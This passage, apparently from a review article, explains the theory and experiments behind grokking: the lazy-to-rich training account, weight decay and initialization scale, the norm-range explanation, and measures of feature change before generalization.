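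The theorem also assumes that the initial output is zero and that the output is twice differentiable in the weights. The second assumption excludes rectified linear units, although Lyu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to them. Standard transformers are not homogeneous, so the theorem does not cover the networks in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking.

Within the formula's range, the delay is inversely proportional to λ but grows only with the logarithm of σ. Halving λ doubles the delay, while σ has to rise from 100 to 10,000 for the same effect. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on modular addition, a larger σ or a smaller λ postponed generalization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fitted delay proportional to 1/λ, with an R² of 0.97.

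### A diagonal network worked by hand

A very small network makes the whole passage visible. The following calculation does not appear in Lyu and colleagues' paper, but it uses one of their models, the diagonal linear network that Woodworth and colleagues also studied. With two inputs, its output is

f = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

All four weights start at σ. The single training example is x = (2, 1) with label y = 2, and the loss is ½(f − y)². Any coefficients with 2b₁ + b₂ = 2 fit the example.

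Gradient flow with weight decay gives

duₖ/dt = 2xₖ(y − f)uₖ − λuₖ and dvₖ/dt = −2xₖ(y − f)vₖ − λvₖ.

Each equation multiplies a weight by a rate, so its solution is an exponential. Define s as 4 times the integral of the training error y − f from the start to time t. Then

uₖ = a e^(xₖs/2) and vₖ = a e^(−xₖs/2), with a = σe^(−λt).

Squaring and subtracting gives the coefficients, since e^z − e^(−z) = 2 sinh z:

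(b₁, b₂) = 2a²(sinh 2s, sinh s).

This is exact at every moment. After the initial fit, f stays close to 2, which fixes s through

a²(2 sinh 2s + sinh s) = 1.

As a falls, s has to rise to maintain the fit. It can rise only if the training error is positive, so weight decay must leave a small error, which drives the entire late change. For small a, the error settles at about λ/4, which is 0.00025 for λ = 0.001.

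For large a, s is small and sinh z ≈ z, so the coefficients are proportional to the training input, (2, 1). For small a, s is large and sinh 2s is far greater than sinh s, so the first coefficient is much larger than the second. The table gives the values in between, with times for σ = 100 and λ = 0.001. Its last two columns show the mean squared error for two true rules, on new inputs whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one.

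| Effective scale a | Time | Coefficients (b₁, b₂) | Test error if the true rule is (1, 0) | Test error if the true rule is (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Just after the fit | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,605 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.194 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 5,809 | (0.873, 0.253) | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 6,908 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.012 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 9,210 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.0001 | 0.190 |

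The first row is the kernel solution, the exact fit with the smallest b₁² + b₂². The last row is close to (1, 0), the exact fit with the smallest |b₁| + |b₂|. The predictor hardly changes for most of the first 4,600 units of time, although the scale of the weights shrinks a hundredfold. If the true rule is (1, 0), the test error then falls from 0.194 to 0.012 over the next 2,300 units.

Setting λ = 0 and starting at σ = a in the equations above gives the same formula for the coefficients. A network that has decayed to an effective scale of 0.1 therefore has nearly the same solution as a new network that started at 0.1 and trained without weight decay, apart from the small remaining error. Weight decay thus moves a single network through all the solutions that Woodworth and colleagues obtained from separate starting scales.

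The example also shows that first-order conditions do not guarantee the minimum norm. The coefficients (0, 2) fit the training example too, and the weights that produce them, with u₂² = 2 and the others at zero, satisfy the weight equation given above. Their squared norm is 2, twice the minimum. This solution would predict badly if the true rule were (1, 0). Gradient flow from equal positive weights avoids it here because u₁ grows faster than u₂, but the general theorem does not rule out convergence to such a point in other networks.

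### Grokking and misgrokking

The theorems establish which predictor the network has early and late in training, but whether the change improves predictions depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues constructed tasks where it improves them and one where it makes them much worse.

In the first experiment, each input has 100,000 coordinates, all +1 or −1, and only three of them determine the label. A diagonal network trained on 256 examples with weight decay λ = 0.001 fitted the training set quickly but predicted new labels poorly. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%. The early kernel solution has the largest margin relative to the ordinary length of its coefficient vector, (Σₖ bₖ²)^½, so it spreads its coefficients over many coordinates. The late solution, if it is globally optimal, has the largest margin relative to Σₖ |bₖ|, which favours a few large coefficients.

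Standard bounds on test error suggest why. With k relevant inputs out of d, the early solution needs on the order of kd examples, or 300,000 here, while the late one needs on the order of k² log d, or about 100. The 256 examples lie between these figures. However, this comparison ignores constants. When they are included, the bound on the late solution's error rate at 256 examples is about 3.7, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theory therefore makes the perfect accuracy seen in the experiment plausible but does not guarantee it.

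The experiment also shows that whether an initialization is "large" depends on the task. The weight vector had an initial length of 128, so if all 200,000 weights started equal, as in the theory, each was only about 0.29. That is still large for this problem, because a fit spread over 100,000 coordinates needs only a very small coefficient on each, which the network can produce by changing its weights by a tiny fraction.

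The second task is to complete a multiplication table. Its entries are ij/97² for i and j from 0 to 96, and the training set is a random 5% of them, about 470 of 9,409. The model represents the table as W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with U and V both starting at 10 times the identity matrix. At that starting point, the kernel between two different entries, which is the inner product of their gradients, is zero unless they are mirror images across the diagonal. The kernel solution therefore fills every unseen entry with 0 unless its mirror image is in the training set.

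A minimum-norm solution behaves very differently from the kernel solution. Minimizing the norm of this model's weights also minimizes the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values, which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. The multiplication table has rank one, since each row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. In the experiment, gradient descent fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped sharply only after about a million steps.

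For the matrix run, with σ = 10 and λ = 0.0001, the delay formula (log σ)/λ gives about 23,000 units of time, or 230,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. This is the right order of magnitude, but the observed delay was about four times as long. The two-input example suggests one reason, since its coefficients had barely changed when the effective scale reached 1. In the matrix run, the effective scale would reach 0.01 after about 690,000 steps.

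Lyu and colleagues prove global optimality only for matrix completion. If small random values perturb the initial matrices, gradient flow almost surely ends at a global minimum of the penalized loss. That minimum is close to the true matrix if the number of observed entries is at least of order d log² d and no row dominates. The proof does not bound the convergence time. For d = 97, d log² d is about 2,000 before constant factors, so the run with 470 entries again did better than the theory guarantees.

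When too few entries are visible, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm can be the wrong table. On their poster, Lyu and colleagues use an example with three rows, (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), in which the 1, the 3s and the 6s are visible. They give the full table as the late solution. Its nuclear norm is 14, but changing the hidden 9 to 8 lowers the norm to about 13.75. The minimum-norm completion of this small table is therefore not the multiplication table, although the principle works on the larger one.

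Lyu and colleagues call the opposite of grokking "misgrokking". The network reaches perfect training and test accuracy early, then loses its test accuracy with further training. They drew a random direction in the input space, labelled Gaussian points by which side of the boundary they fell on, and pushed the two classes apart along that direction to leave a gap of 25. They then trained a diagonal network on 32 examples. The kernel solution suits this task because the classes have a large ordinary margin, and test accuracy reached 100%. After much longer training, it fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level.

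The true rule in this task depends slightly on each of many coordinates, so its margin is small relative to the sum of its absolute coefficients. The late phase favours a rule that relies on fewer coordinates and can separate 32 training examples partly by chance. The last column of the two-input table shows the same effect on a small scale: the movement that helps under one true rule hurts under the other. Misgrokking confirms the proposed mechanism in a way that another successful run could not. It also shows that smaller weights or richer features don't always improve predictions.

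### Slow movement along the zero-loss set

Lyu and colleagues' theorems identify the predictor before and after the change but do not describe the path between them. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, describes that path for a wider class of models, including networks that are not homogeneous. Its analysis keeps the initial weights fixed, at any scale, and lets only λ go to zero.

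For a small λ, training then has a fast phase and a slow one. Over any fixed length of time, weight decay has almost no effect, and the weights follow the path they would take without it. In an overparameterized network this path usually ends at zero training loss, at one point of a large connected set of exact fits. The effect of weight decay appears only over times of order 1/λ. Measured in the rescaled time τ = λt, the weights then follow

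dw/dτ = −P(w)w,

where P(w) keeps the part of a vector that points along the set of exact fits and removes the rest. Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward zero. Some of this pull would spoil the fit, and the loss cancels that part. The remainder slides the weights along the set and steadily reduces their norm. For the two-input network above, this slow path consists of the coefficients in the table.

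The transition between the phases happens at a time of order log(1/λ), which is much earlier than 1/λ when λ is small. However small λ is, a network that trains long enough can therefore end far from the point it would reach without weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir attribute grokking to this difference.

They also prove more about the end of training than Lyu and colleagues do. As λ goes to zero, the final weights approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimum norm among weights that fit the training data exactly. The earlier theorem covers only certain moments in a window. If the slow path converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, the network with small λ ends near that minimum, but the result does not prove that the minimum is global.

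Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir make different assumptions from Lyu and colleagues. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the weights stay bounded when the network trains without weight decay. The second assumption excludes classification tasks that the network can separate perfectly, because its weights would grow without bound. They also assume that the exact fits form a smooth surface and that the loss rises at least quadratically in every direction away from it. For matrix completion, they can verify this last assumption only after removing singular points, and they leave open how to treat those points.

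Their experiments show the two phases at moderate scales. In one, they trained a factored model with λ = 0.001 on half the entries of a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank three. By time 1 the model had fitted those entries with many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three singular values began to decay, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. In another experiment, they trained a network of 100 rectified linear units on 10 points from a function built from three such units. The network fitted the points by time 1, but its curve matched the function poorly. Its weight norm then declined until, at around time 100,000, the curve was close to the true one. The theorem does not cover rectified linear units, so this result suggests that its smoothness assumption is stricter than necessary.

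None of the theorem's conclusions concern test error. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir describe it as a result about optimization alone, with no statistical assumptions about the data. They connect it to grokking through the common observation that solutions with smaller weights generalize better, but misgrokking shows that this does not always hold. Predicting a late improvement on a given task therefore requires a separate argument that its low-norm solutions generalize well, such as one based on the low rank of the multiplication table.

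The slow phase doesn't have to involve feature learning either. The theorem covers linear regression, f = w·x, with fewer examples than coordinates. Any part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs has no effect on the training loss but does affect predictions on new inputs. Weight decay shrinks this part as e^(−λt), so the test loss can fall long after the model has fit the training data. The model's NTK is x·x′, which never changes. A slow decline in the weight norm is therefore compatible with a change from lazy to rich training but can't by itself show that one occurred.

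Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' runs appear to show it occurring, but the features in those runs changed while some training error remained. With weight decay, test error can start to improve after the network has essentially finished fitting the training data, so the delay can be much longer.

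A network can also keep changing after it has fitted its data without weight decay (λ = 0). In classification with cross-entropy or exponential loss, gradient flow on a homogeneous network eventually approaches the first-order conditions for maximum margin, but this can be extremely slow. In one such run on modular addition by Lyu and colleagues, test accuracy climbed to 100% only as the equivalent continuous time rose from 10^100 to 10^10,000. They could reach these times only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell.

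Random label noise can replace weight decay in regression. In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to a diagonal network that learns a linear rule with few relevant inputs, with fresh noise added to the label at each training step. For a small learning rate η, the network is still at its first, poorly generalizing fit when the number of steps is of order 1/η^1.5. Once the number is of order 1/η², the noise has moved the network along the set of exact fits, and its test loss approaches zero as training continues on that timescale.

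## Experiments that vary the initialization scale

A year before Lyu and colleagues proved their theorems, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed in *Omnigrok* that large initial weights can cause grokking on non-arithmetic data. They multiplied a network's standard initial weights by a factor σ and trained the network on a small part of the usual training set. Under these conditions, networks that normally generalize while fitting their training data generalized only later.

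### Digits, film reviews and molecules

| Task | Network | Training examples | σ | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate another network | Three layers, tanh units | 100 | 2 | 0.03 | Test accuracy rises late |
| Recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three layers, rectified linear units, width 200 | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 | Varied | Fits quickly, generalizes much later |
| Classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDb) | Two-layer LSTM, which reads word by word | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize at around 1,000 |
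| Predict the polarizability of molecules (QM9) | Graph network with two convolutional layers | 200 | 3 | 0 | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

The digit and molecule networks minimized squared error, and the review network minimized cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues had to raise σ to about 100 to get grokking on digits with cross-entropy. Test accuracy reached 30–40% early, stayed there for a long time, then rose to about 75%. The review network generalized late but without a sharp jump. Its comparison run had standard initial weights and no weight decay, so it differed from the grokking run in two settings. On all three real datasets, delayed generalization required both a small training set and large initial weights.

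In the imitation task, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with the same architecture and standard random weights. This experiment is the best controlled of the four because it varied σ and λ separately. Students that started at σ = 0.5 generalized quickly whether λ was 0, 0.03 or 1. Students that started at σ = 2 did not generalize without weight decay (λ = 0), generalized late with λ = 0.03, and generalized sooner with λ = 1. The time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. Accuracy here is the share of outputs within 0.01 of the target. Kumar and colleagues later showed that changing this tolerance can make grokking appear or disappear on this task.

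### The norm-range explanation

Liu and colleagues explain these results by the weight norm ‖w‖. For each value of the norm, they minimized the training loss while rescaling the weights to that norm after every step. They plotted the resulting training and test losses against the norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above some value. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a norm w_c. Liu and colleagues call the range around w_c the "Goldilocks zone", a term they take from earlier work.

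A network that starts far above w_c soon reaches an exact fit nearby, where the training loss has almost no gradient. Weight decay then shrinks the norm as e^(−λt), and the network enters the favourable range after about

t ≈ ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/λ.

This formula has the same form as the (log σ)/λ that Lyu and colleagues later derived, but the reasoning is different. In their theory, the weights shrink until the network can no longer fit the training data without changing its features. In the norm-range explanation, the weights shrink to a scale at which solutions that fit the training data tend to generalize.

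The dependence on 1/λ therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Liu and colleagues confirmed it over roughly two orders of magnitude for a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. On MNIST with σ = 9, it held for λ between about 0.1 and 1, but with weaker decay the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts. Kumar and colleagues derive the same dependence from an earlier theorem that weight decay changes the NTK at a rate proportional to λ. The molecule run is harder to account for with the norm-range explanation, because it used no weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularization took its place.

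The transformer grokked without enlarged initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers. For a modulus p, the later layers have to learn on the order of p² sums when the embeddings are random, which takes large weights, but only on the order of p cases when the embeddings are well ordered, so the same weights are then too large. In the transformer run, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues started a transformer at 0.8 of the standard scale and held its norm constant, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. On MNIST, a better representation gains little because raw images of digits already support good predictions.

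Both this version of the norm-range explanation and the laziness account include a change in features, but they differ on why large weights delay it.

### Modular addition from a zero output

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of σ in a simpler setting. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 rectified linear units to compute a + b modulo 97 from 40% of the 9,409 pairs, about 3,760 examples. They used cross-entropy loss, plain gradient descent on the full training set, a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 10⁻⁴. At the standard scale, training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps.

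Raising σ from 1 to 100 delayed the jump. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ at each step, so it alone would need about 23 million steps to undo a hundredfold enlargement. Even at σ = 1, a weight that received no gradient would still be at about 14% of its initial size after ten million steps. A larger λ brought the jump forward, but training accuracy eventually collapsed when λ exceeded a fairly small value.

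For the sweep over σ, Lyu and colleagues initialized the output layer to zero. With a random output layer, a two-layer network at σ = 100 started with outputs 10,000 times their usual size, which made training unstable.

The first is that large outputs can stop a larger σ from making training lazier. In a homogeneous network with q layers, σ multiplies the initial output f₀ by σ^q, its slope by σ^(q−1) and its curvature by σ^(q−2). Once f₀ is much larger than the labels, Chizat and colleagues' criterion is approximately

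κ ≈ ‖f₀‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖²,

in which all the powers of σ cancel. Further enlargement then leaves κ unchanged. If f₀ is zero, κ falls as σ^(−q) instead.

The second problem is that test accuracy can rise late while the features stay fixed. A lazy network that starts from a large random function corrects it at the training inputs but keeps part of it everywhere else. This remainder can dominate the test error until weight decay shrinks it, roughly in proportion to σ^q e^(−qλt).

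*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows such a misleading curve. In a run with σ = 10 and λ = 10⁻⁵, the test error fell abruptly when the weights became small, because the outputs became small too. The curve looked like grokking on a linear scale, but a logarithmic scale showed that the model had not learned the target.

Liu and colleagues report no correction of this kind for MNIST, where σ = 9 multiplies the output of a three-layer network by about 729. Their accuracy curve therefore can't distinguish feature learning from the decay of the initial random function. *Two Speeds of Learning* disputes that the features in this run improve at all.

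Because the output layer starts at zero, σ enlarges only the first layer, so the sweep increases the imbalance between the two layers as well as the size of the weights. At the first step the hidden weights receive no gradient and only the output weights learn, as in the two-weight example with a = 0 and b = 2σ. Nam and colleagues cite earlier work in which a transformer with larger weights in its later layers generalized with less delay on modular arithmetic. In Lyu and colleagues' sweep, the larger weights and the greater imbalance both push the network toward lazy training, so the result supports the laziness account but doesn't isolate the effect of weight size.

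Kumar and colleagues instead subtract the network's initial output, without changing the layers. This remedy is imperfect with weight decay, because the decay shrinks the network's own output but not the subtracted function.

### Changing the output scale at a fixed norm

Lyu and colleagues object that the norm-range explanation does not say why a favourable range should exist. Rescaling all the weights of a homogeneous network leaves the predicted class unchanged, so every classifier that the network can represent at one norm is available at every other norm. Small weights cannot be necessary to express a good classifier, and the norm must matter through its effect on training. (The objection is weaker for regression, where rescaling does change the predictions.)

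Kumar and colleagues propose that large weights matter only because they make training lazy. If so, making training lazy in other ways, without changing the weight norm, should have the same effect. Varying the output scale α tests this prediction.

A short calculation shows why α and σ trade off through the product ασ². Write the weights as w = σω, so that ω starts at the standard scale. In a homogeneous two-layer network, the output is then

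αf(w, x) = ασ²f(ω, x),

and gradient flow without weight decay becomes

dω/dt = −(1/σ²)∇L(ω).

The factor 1/σ² changes only how fast ω moves. The path of ω and the final predictor depend on α and σ only through ασ². The relative weight movement ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖ does too, because σ cancels. This explains why Kumar and colleagues found that ασ² determines both the weight movement and the final test loss.

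Nam and colleagues solve a linear version exactly. Their network has an input weight and an output weight for each neuron, and its initial output is zero. Let r be the size of the target divided by the initial size of the weights, with the output scale included, so that r is proportional to 1/(ασ²). If the two weights of each neuron start equal in size, training multiplies the squared weights of the neurons that push in the right direction by

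r + √(1 + r²).

At r = 0.01 they grow by 1% and the network is lazy, while at r = 10 they grow twentyfold. Nam and colleagues call the inverse of r the weight-to-target ratio. Large weights, a large output scale and small labels all increase this ratio.

The same substitution extends the delay formula for networks with weight decay. The kernel phase ends when α times the effective scale to the power q is about 1, which gives

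t ≈ log(ασ^q)/(qλ).

For α = 1 this is again (log σ)/λ. With weight decay, α can therefore still be exchanged for σ without changing the length of the kernel phase, but the training paths as a whole are no longer exactly equivalent.

Kumar and colleagues ran the test on three of the settings in which Liu and colleagues had studied grokking:

| Setting | Lower α | Higher α |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, enlarged initial weights | Delay shrinks continuously and is gone at α = 0.0001 | Delay grows |
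| Student and teacher, student weights doubled | Delay disappears | Delay grows |
| One-layer transformer, modular addition, AdamW and cross-entropy | Delay is gone at α = 0.15 | Delay grows |

In every case, the initial weight norm stayed the same. If w_c were a fixed number, changing α should have made no difference.

A more flexible norm-range explanation can also account for these results. In a homogeneous network, the losses that Liu and colleagues plotted depend on the norm only through α‖w‖^q, so the favourable norm w_c is proportional to α^(−1/q). Lowering α raises the favourable range toward the network's norm without lowering the norm itself. The sweeps therefore show that the scale of the output function matters, rather than the size of the weights as such, but they do not by themselves show that this scale works by keeping the features fixed.

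Kumar and colleagues also varied α and the weight decay λ together in the transformer. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 while keeping λ at 5 brought it back. In their interpretation, weight decay forces the NTK to change, and a large α resists that change. The direction of both effects fits the laziness account, but the evidence consists of learning curves at three settings, with no NTK measurements from those runs.

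### Grokking while the norm rises

The norm rose in Kumar and colleagues' own runs without weight decay, which is harder to reconcile with the norm-range explanation. On modular addition, they saw the same learning curves for several primes between 13 and 31. In one of these runs, training accuracy reached 100% when the training loss was about 0.06, and the training loss then kept falling. The test loss fell below 0.06 only later, when test accuracy rose.

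*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports a similar result with Adam, an adaptive optimizer. Without weight decay, networks grokked on modular addition and subtraction while their weight norm rose continuously. Grokking on these tasks therefore does not require a falling norm.

With weight decay, the weight norm usually falls. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training configurations, 14 of which had a substantial delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorization did not predict the time of generalization (rank correlation 0.06), although 14 runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. A logarithmic delay law would produce roughly this pattern, because the delay would depend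 much more on the rate of decay than on the starting norm.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of width 512 grokked at similar norms, with a spread of 14.5% around the mean. It concluded that the activation function affects how fast a network reaches a threshold norm but not the threshold itself. This evidence is observational. Weight decay lowers the norm during any long delay, so the norm will be low when the network generalizes, whether or not the low norm helped cause generalization.

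### Holding the norm constant

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm directly. They trained a two-layer network with learned embeddings on addition modulo 59, using 40% of the pairs, AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. Without intervention, the network's norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the network grokked at a norm of about 54.6. This value varied by only 1–2% when they changed the training fraction from 30% to 65%.

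They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and data, but after memorization they rescaled the weights at every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They did the same with an attention model that had no LayerNorm, an operation that brings a layer's activations to a standard size. Each entry is a median over 16 random seeds:

| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Steps to grok, two-layer network | Steps to grok, attention model |
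|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Truong and colleagues held the networks' norm fixed at different values, and the networks grokked at every one, so none of these norms was a threshold that they had to cross. The delay before grokking grew exponentially with the norm. A 35% increase in the norm multiplied the delay by nine in one model and by about a hundred in the other. At 1.30 times the usual norm, no two-layer network grokked before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have found no generalization at that norm. The learning rate had a much smaller effect. Increasing it eightfold typically cut the delay by a factor of about two, whereas the delay varied nineteenfold across the full range of norms.

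These results weaken the idea that grokking requires a particular norm but strengthen the idea that scale controls its speed. They also fit the laziness account, because a network with a fixed norm can't become richer by shrinking its weights. The runs with LayerNorm support the same conclusions. With LayerNorm, the size of most weights has little effect on the output, and the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent from run to run. Only the norm of the final layer, which sets the size of the output, stayed consistent, and holding the norm of any single group of weights fixed had only a weak effect on the delay. However, Truong and colleagues did not measure the NTK, so the link to lazy training remains an interpretation.

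Other controls show that the right norm isn't enough. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a loss that favours representations with the true structure of the task. In the fastest case, the network generalized at epoch 2,000, which was 2.75 times as fast as the same seed without the extra loss. The extra loss also raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When the experimenters imposed the recorded norms, epoch by epoch, on ordinary training from the same initial weights, none of the 15 runs generalized.

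*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a related control with 30 runs. It concludes that a change in the network's representation, rather than a change in the norm, is the immediate sign of coming generalization. The norm can slow or speed learning without determining what the network learns, and in these experiments generalization depended on the content of the representation.

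### Networks at their ordinary scale

The experiments establish that changing the initialization scale can create, lengthen or remove the delay, but not that networks which grok at ordinary initialization start lazy. Raising σ may add a lazy phase to a network that had none, and lowering α may speed up feature learning in a network that was already changing its features slowly. Either effect would make the delay respond to scale as the experiments found. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* gives another reason for caution. In the model it solves mathematically, initialization, signal strength, weight decay, sample size and input dimension can produce similar learning curves through distinct mechanisms.

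The initial scale may have little effect on the time to grok when it is near its ordinary value. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, after memorization, to a norm between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual value at grokking, then let training continue freely. The time to grok stayed within about 15% of that in runs without rescaling. Starting from a low norm did not speed up generalization, because the norm returned to its usual course. This suggests that holding the norm constant, rather than starting with a smaller one, removed the delay in Liu and colleagues' transformer.

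The effect is about as large as weight decay would allow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, the weights lose 0.1% of their size per step, so undoing a 30% enlargement takes only about 260 steps. Undoing a hundredfold enlargement would take about 4,600, more than the entire delay at the usual norm. With Lyu and colleagues' much weaker decay, undoing a 30% enlargement would take about 1.3 million steps.

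*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) found that the delay before generalization grew nearly linearly with the initialization scale σ. Under the logarithmic law, the delay would grow more and more slowly as σ increased, so the law does not describe every network in which large initial weights make generalization late.

A more direct check is to train a network alongside its linear approximation and see when the two diverge. Kumar and colleagues did this for two of the settings above. On the student–teacher task, where they had enlarged the weights, the linear approximation matched the network until the loss had halved. The transformer, which started at its ordinary scale, still grokked even though its loss diverged from the linear approximation's early in training. Kumar and colleagues attribute this early divergence to weight decay and note that adaptive optimizers may also contribute. They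 conclude that a change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary.

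## Whether features change before test accuracy rises

The plateau in a grokking run is the period after the network fits the training data and before test accuracy rises. The lazy-to-rich account predicts that features stay nearly fixed during this period. Learning curves can't test this prediction, because slowly improving features can produce the same plateau as fixed ones. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks, and in most cases they found that features were already changing during the plateau. The larger these early changes are, the more they count against the account.

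### Hidden progress on the plateau

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it used by the end of training. The network represents a number a by sin(ωa) and cos(ωa) for a few frequencies ω. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine the two inputs into sin(ω(a + b)) and cos(ω(a + b)), and computes the answer from these.

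Because they knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. One of their measures, the excluded loss, is the training loss after they delete the components at those frequencies from the output. Deleting them barely hurts a network that has only memorized its examples. The excluded loss began to rise on the plateau, so the network already relied on periodic features while it still failed on new sums. The test loss fell later, as the memorized part of the solution faded.

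Researchers call such a quantity a progress measure. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had earlier used one, also based on Fourier analysis, for a task called sparse parity. Only someone who knows the final solution can choose the right frequencies. These measures show that useful features exist on the plateau, but they don't track how far the NTK has moved from its initial value.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto, in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, tracked the same periodic structure in one-layer transformers with LayerNorm at different points. They took a Fourier transform of the table of number embeddings and divided the variance between frequencies by the variance within them. A ratio above 1 indicates clear periodic structure. The version with LayerNorm at the input to the MLP, the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention, was the first to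 pass 1 and the first to generalize. The version without LayerNorm was the slowest of the four main versions at both. All four ended with periodic solutions.

They attribute the delay to the network's early reliance on the lengths of the vectors entering the MLP, not to lazy training. During training without LayerNorm, they repeatedly computed what the training loss would be if the vector entering the MLP had length one. This loss was far higher than the ordinary training loss during memorization and fell as the network grokked, so the early fit depended heavily on vector length. LayerNorm before the MLP removes this shortcut. By contrast, a network with LayerNorm on the inputs that determine the attention weights did not generalize within 10,000 epochs. These interventions show that architecture can speed up or block the growth of useful features, but they don't establish whether the features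 were fixed or changing slowly before test accuracy rose.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use measures that do not depend on the algorithm the network learns. They write the network as

f(x) = Wφ(x).

The encoder φ is everything up to the last hidden layer, and the readout W is the final linear layer, which turns the representation φ(x) into one score per label.

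Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. The representations of all inputs with one label form a cloud of points. When the clouds for two labels are projected onto a random subspace, the critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary can still separate them half the time. A low value means the classes are easy to tell apart from many directions.

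This differs from the accuracy of the best classifier. Suppose, for example, that two Gaussian clouds in the plane have centres at +1 and −1 on the horizontal axis and a horizontal spread of 0.5. A vertical boundary classifies 98% of the points correctly whatever the vertical spread is. If we project the points onto a line at 45 degrees, accuracy is still about 98% for a vertical spread of 0.05 but drops to 58% for a spread of 5. The best boundary is equally good in both cases, but a good boundary for the readout is easier to learn from limited data when the vertical spread is small.

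To check that the critical dimension tracks feature learning, Chou and colleagues repeated an experiment from their earlier work, training two-layer networks at five settings from lazy to rich. The critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training. The relative weight change and the alignment between the NTK and the labels each put some settings in the wrong order at some stage.

They then applied the measure to three tasks. In sparse parity, each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three. The table gives the grokking run first and the comparison run without grokking second. The output factor β multiplies the initial weights of the final layer.

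| Task | Network | Training examples | Output factor β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 (6,328 pairs) | Fully connected | 3,164 / 3,797 | 1 / 0.005 | 0.0005 / 0.01 |
| | Transformer | 3,797 / 3,797 | 2 / 0.3 | 0.0005 / 0.0033 |
| Composition of permutations (120 classes, 14,400 pairs) | Fully connected | 6,000 / 10,800 | 1 / 0.01 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| | Transformer | 5,760 / 10,800 | 1 / 0.1 | 0.001 / 0.01 |
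| Parity of 3 bits out of 40 | Fully connected | 1,200 / 5,000 | 1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 1 |
| | Transformer | 1,000 / 5,000 | 1 / 1 | 0.001 / 0.0005 |

Five of the six grokking runs used β = 1, with no artificial enlargement to make the networks lazy. These runs therefore provide evidence about whether networks that grok at ordinary initialization start lazy. Experiments that vary the scale cannot settle that question.

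Chou and colleagues define the onset of grokking as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% for the parity task, where guessing gives 50%. The critical dimension fell gradually from the start of training. Roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training examples came before onset, depending on the task and network, compared with 5–50% on test examples. If the features had stayed fixed until onset, both shares would have been close to zero.

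At the lower end of the test range, 95% of the improvement in unseen examples came after onset, which is close to what the lazy account predicts. The shares also include change from before training accuracy reached 99%, so not all of the early change happened on the plateau. Each result is an average over three random seeds, and the parity transformer grokked clearly with only one of its three.

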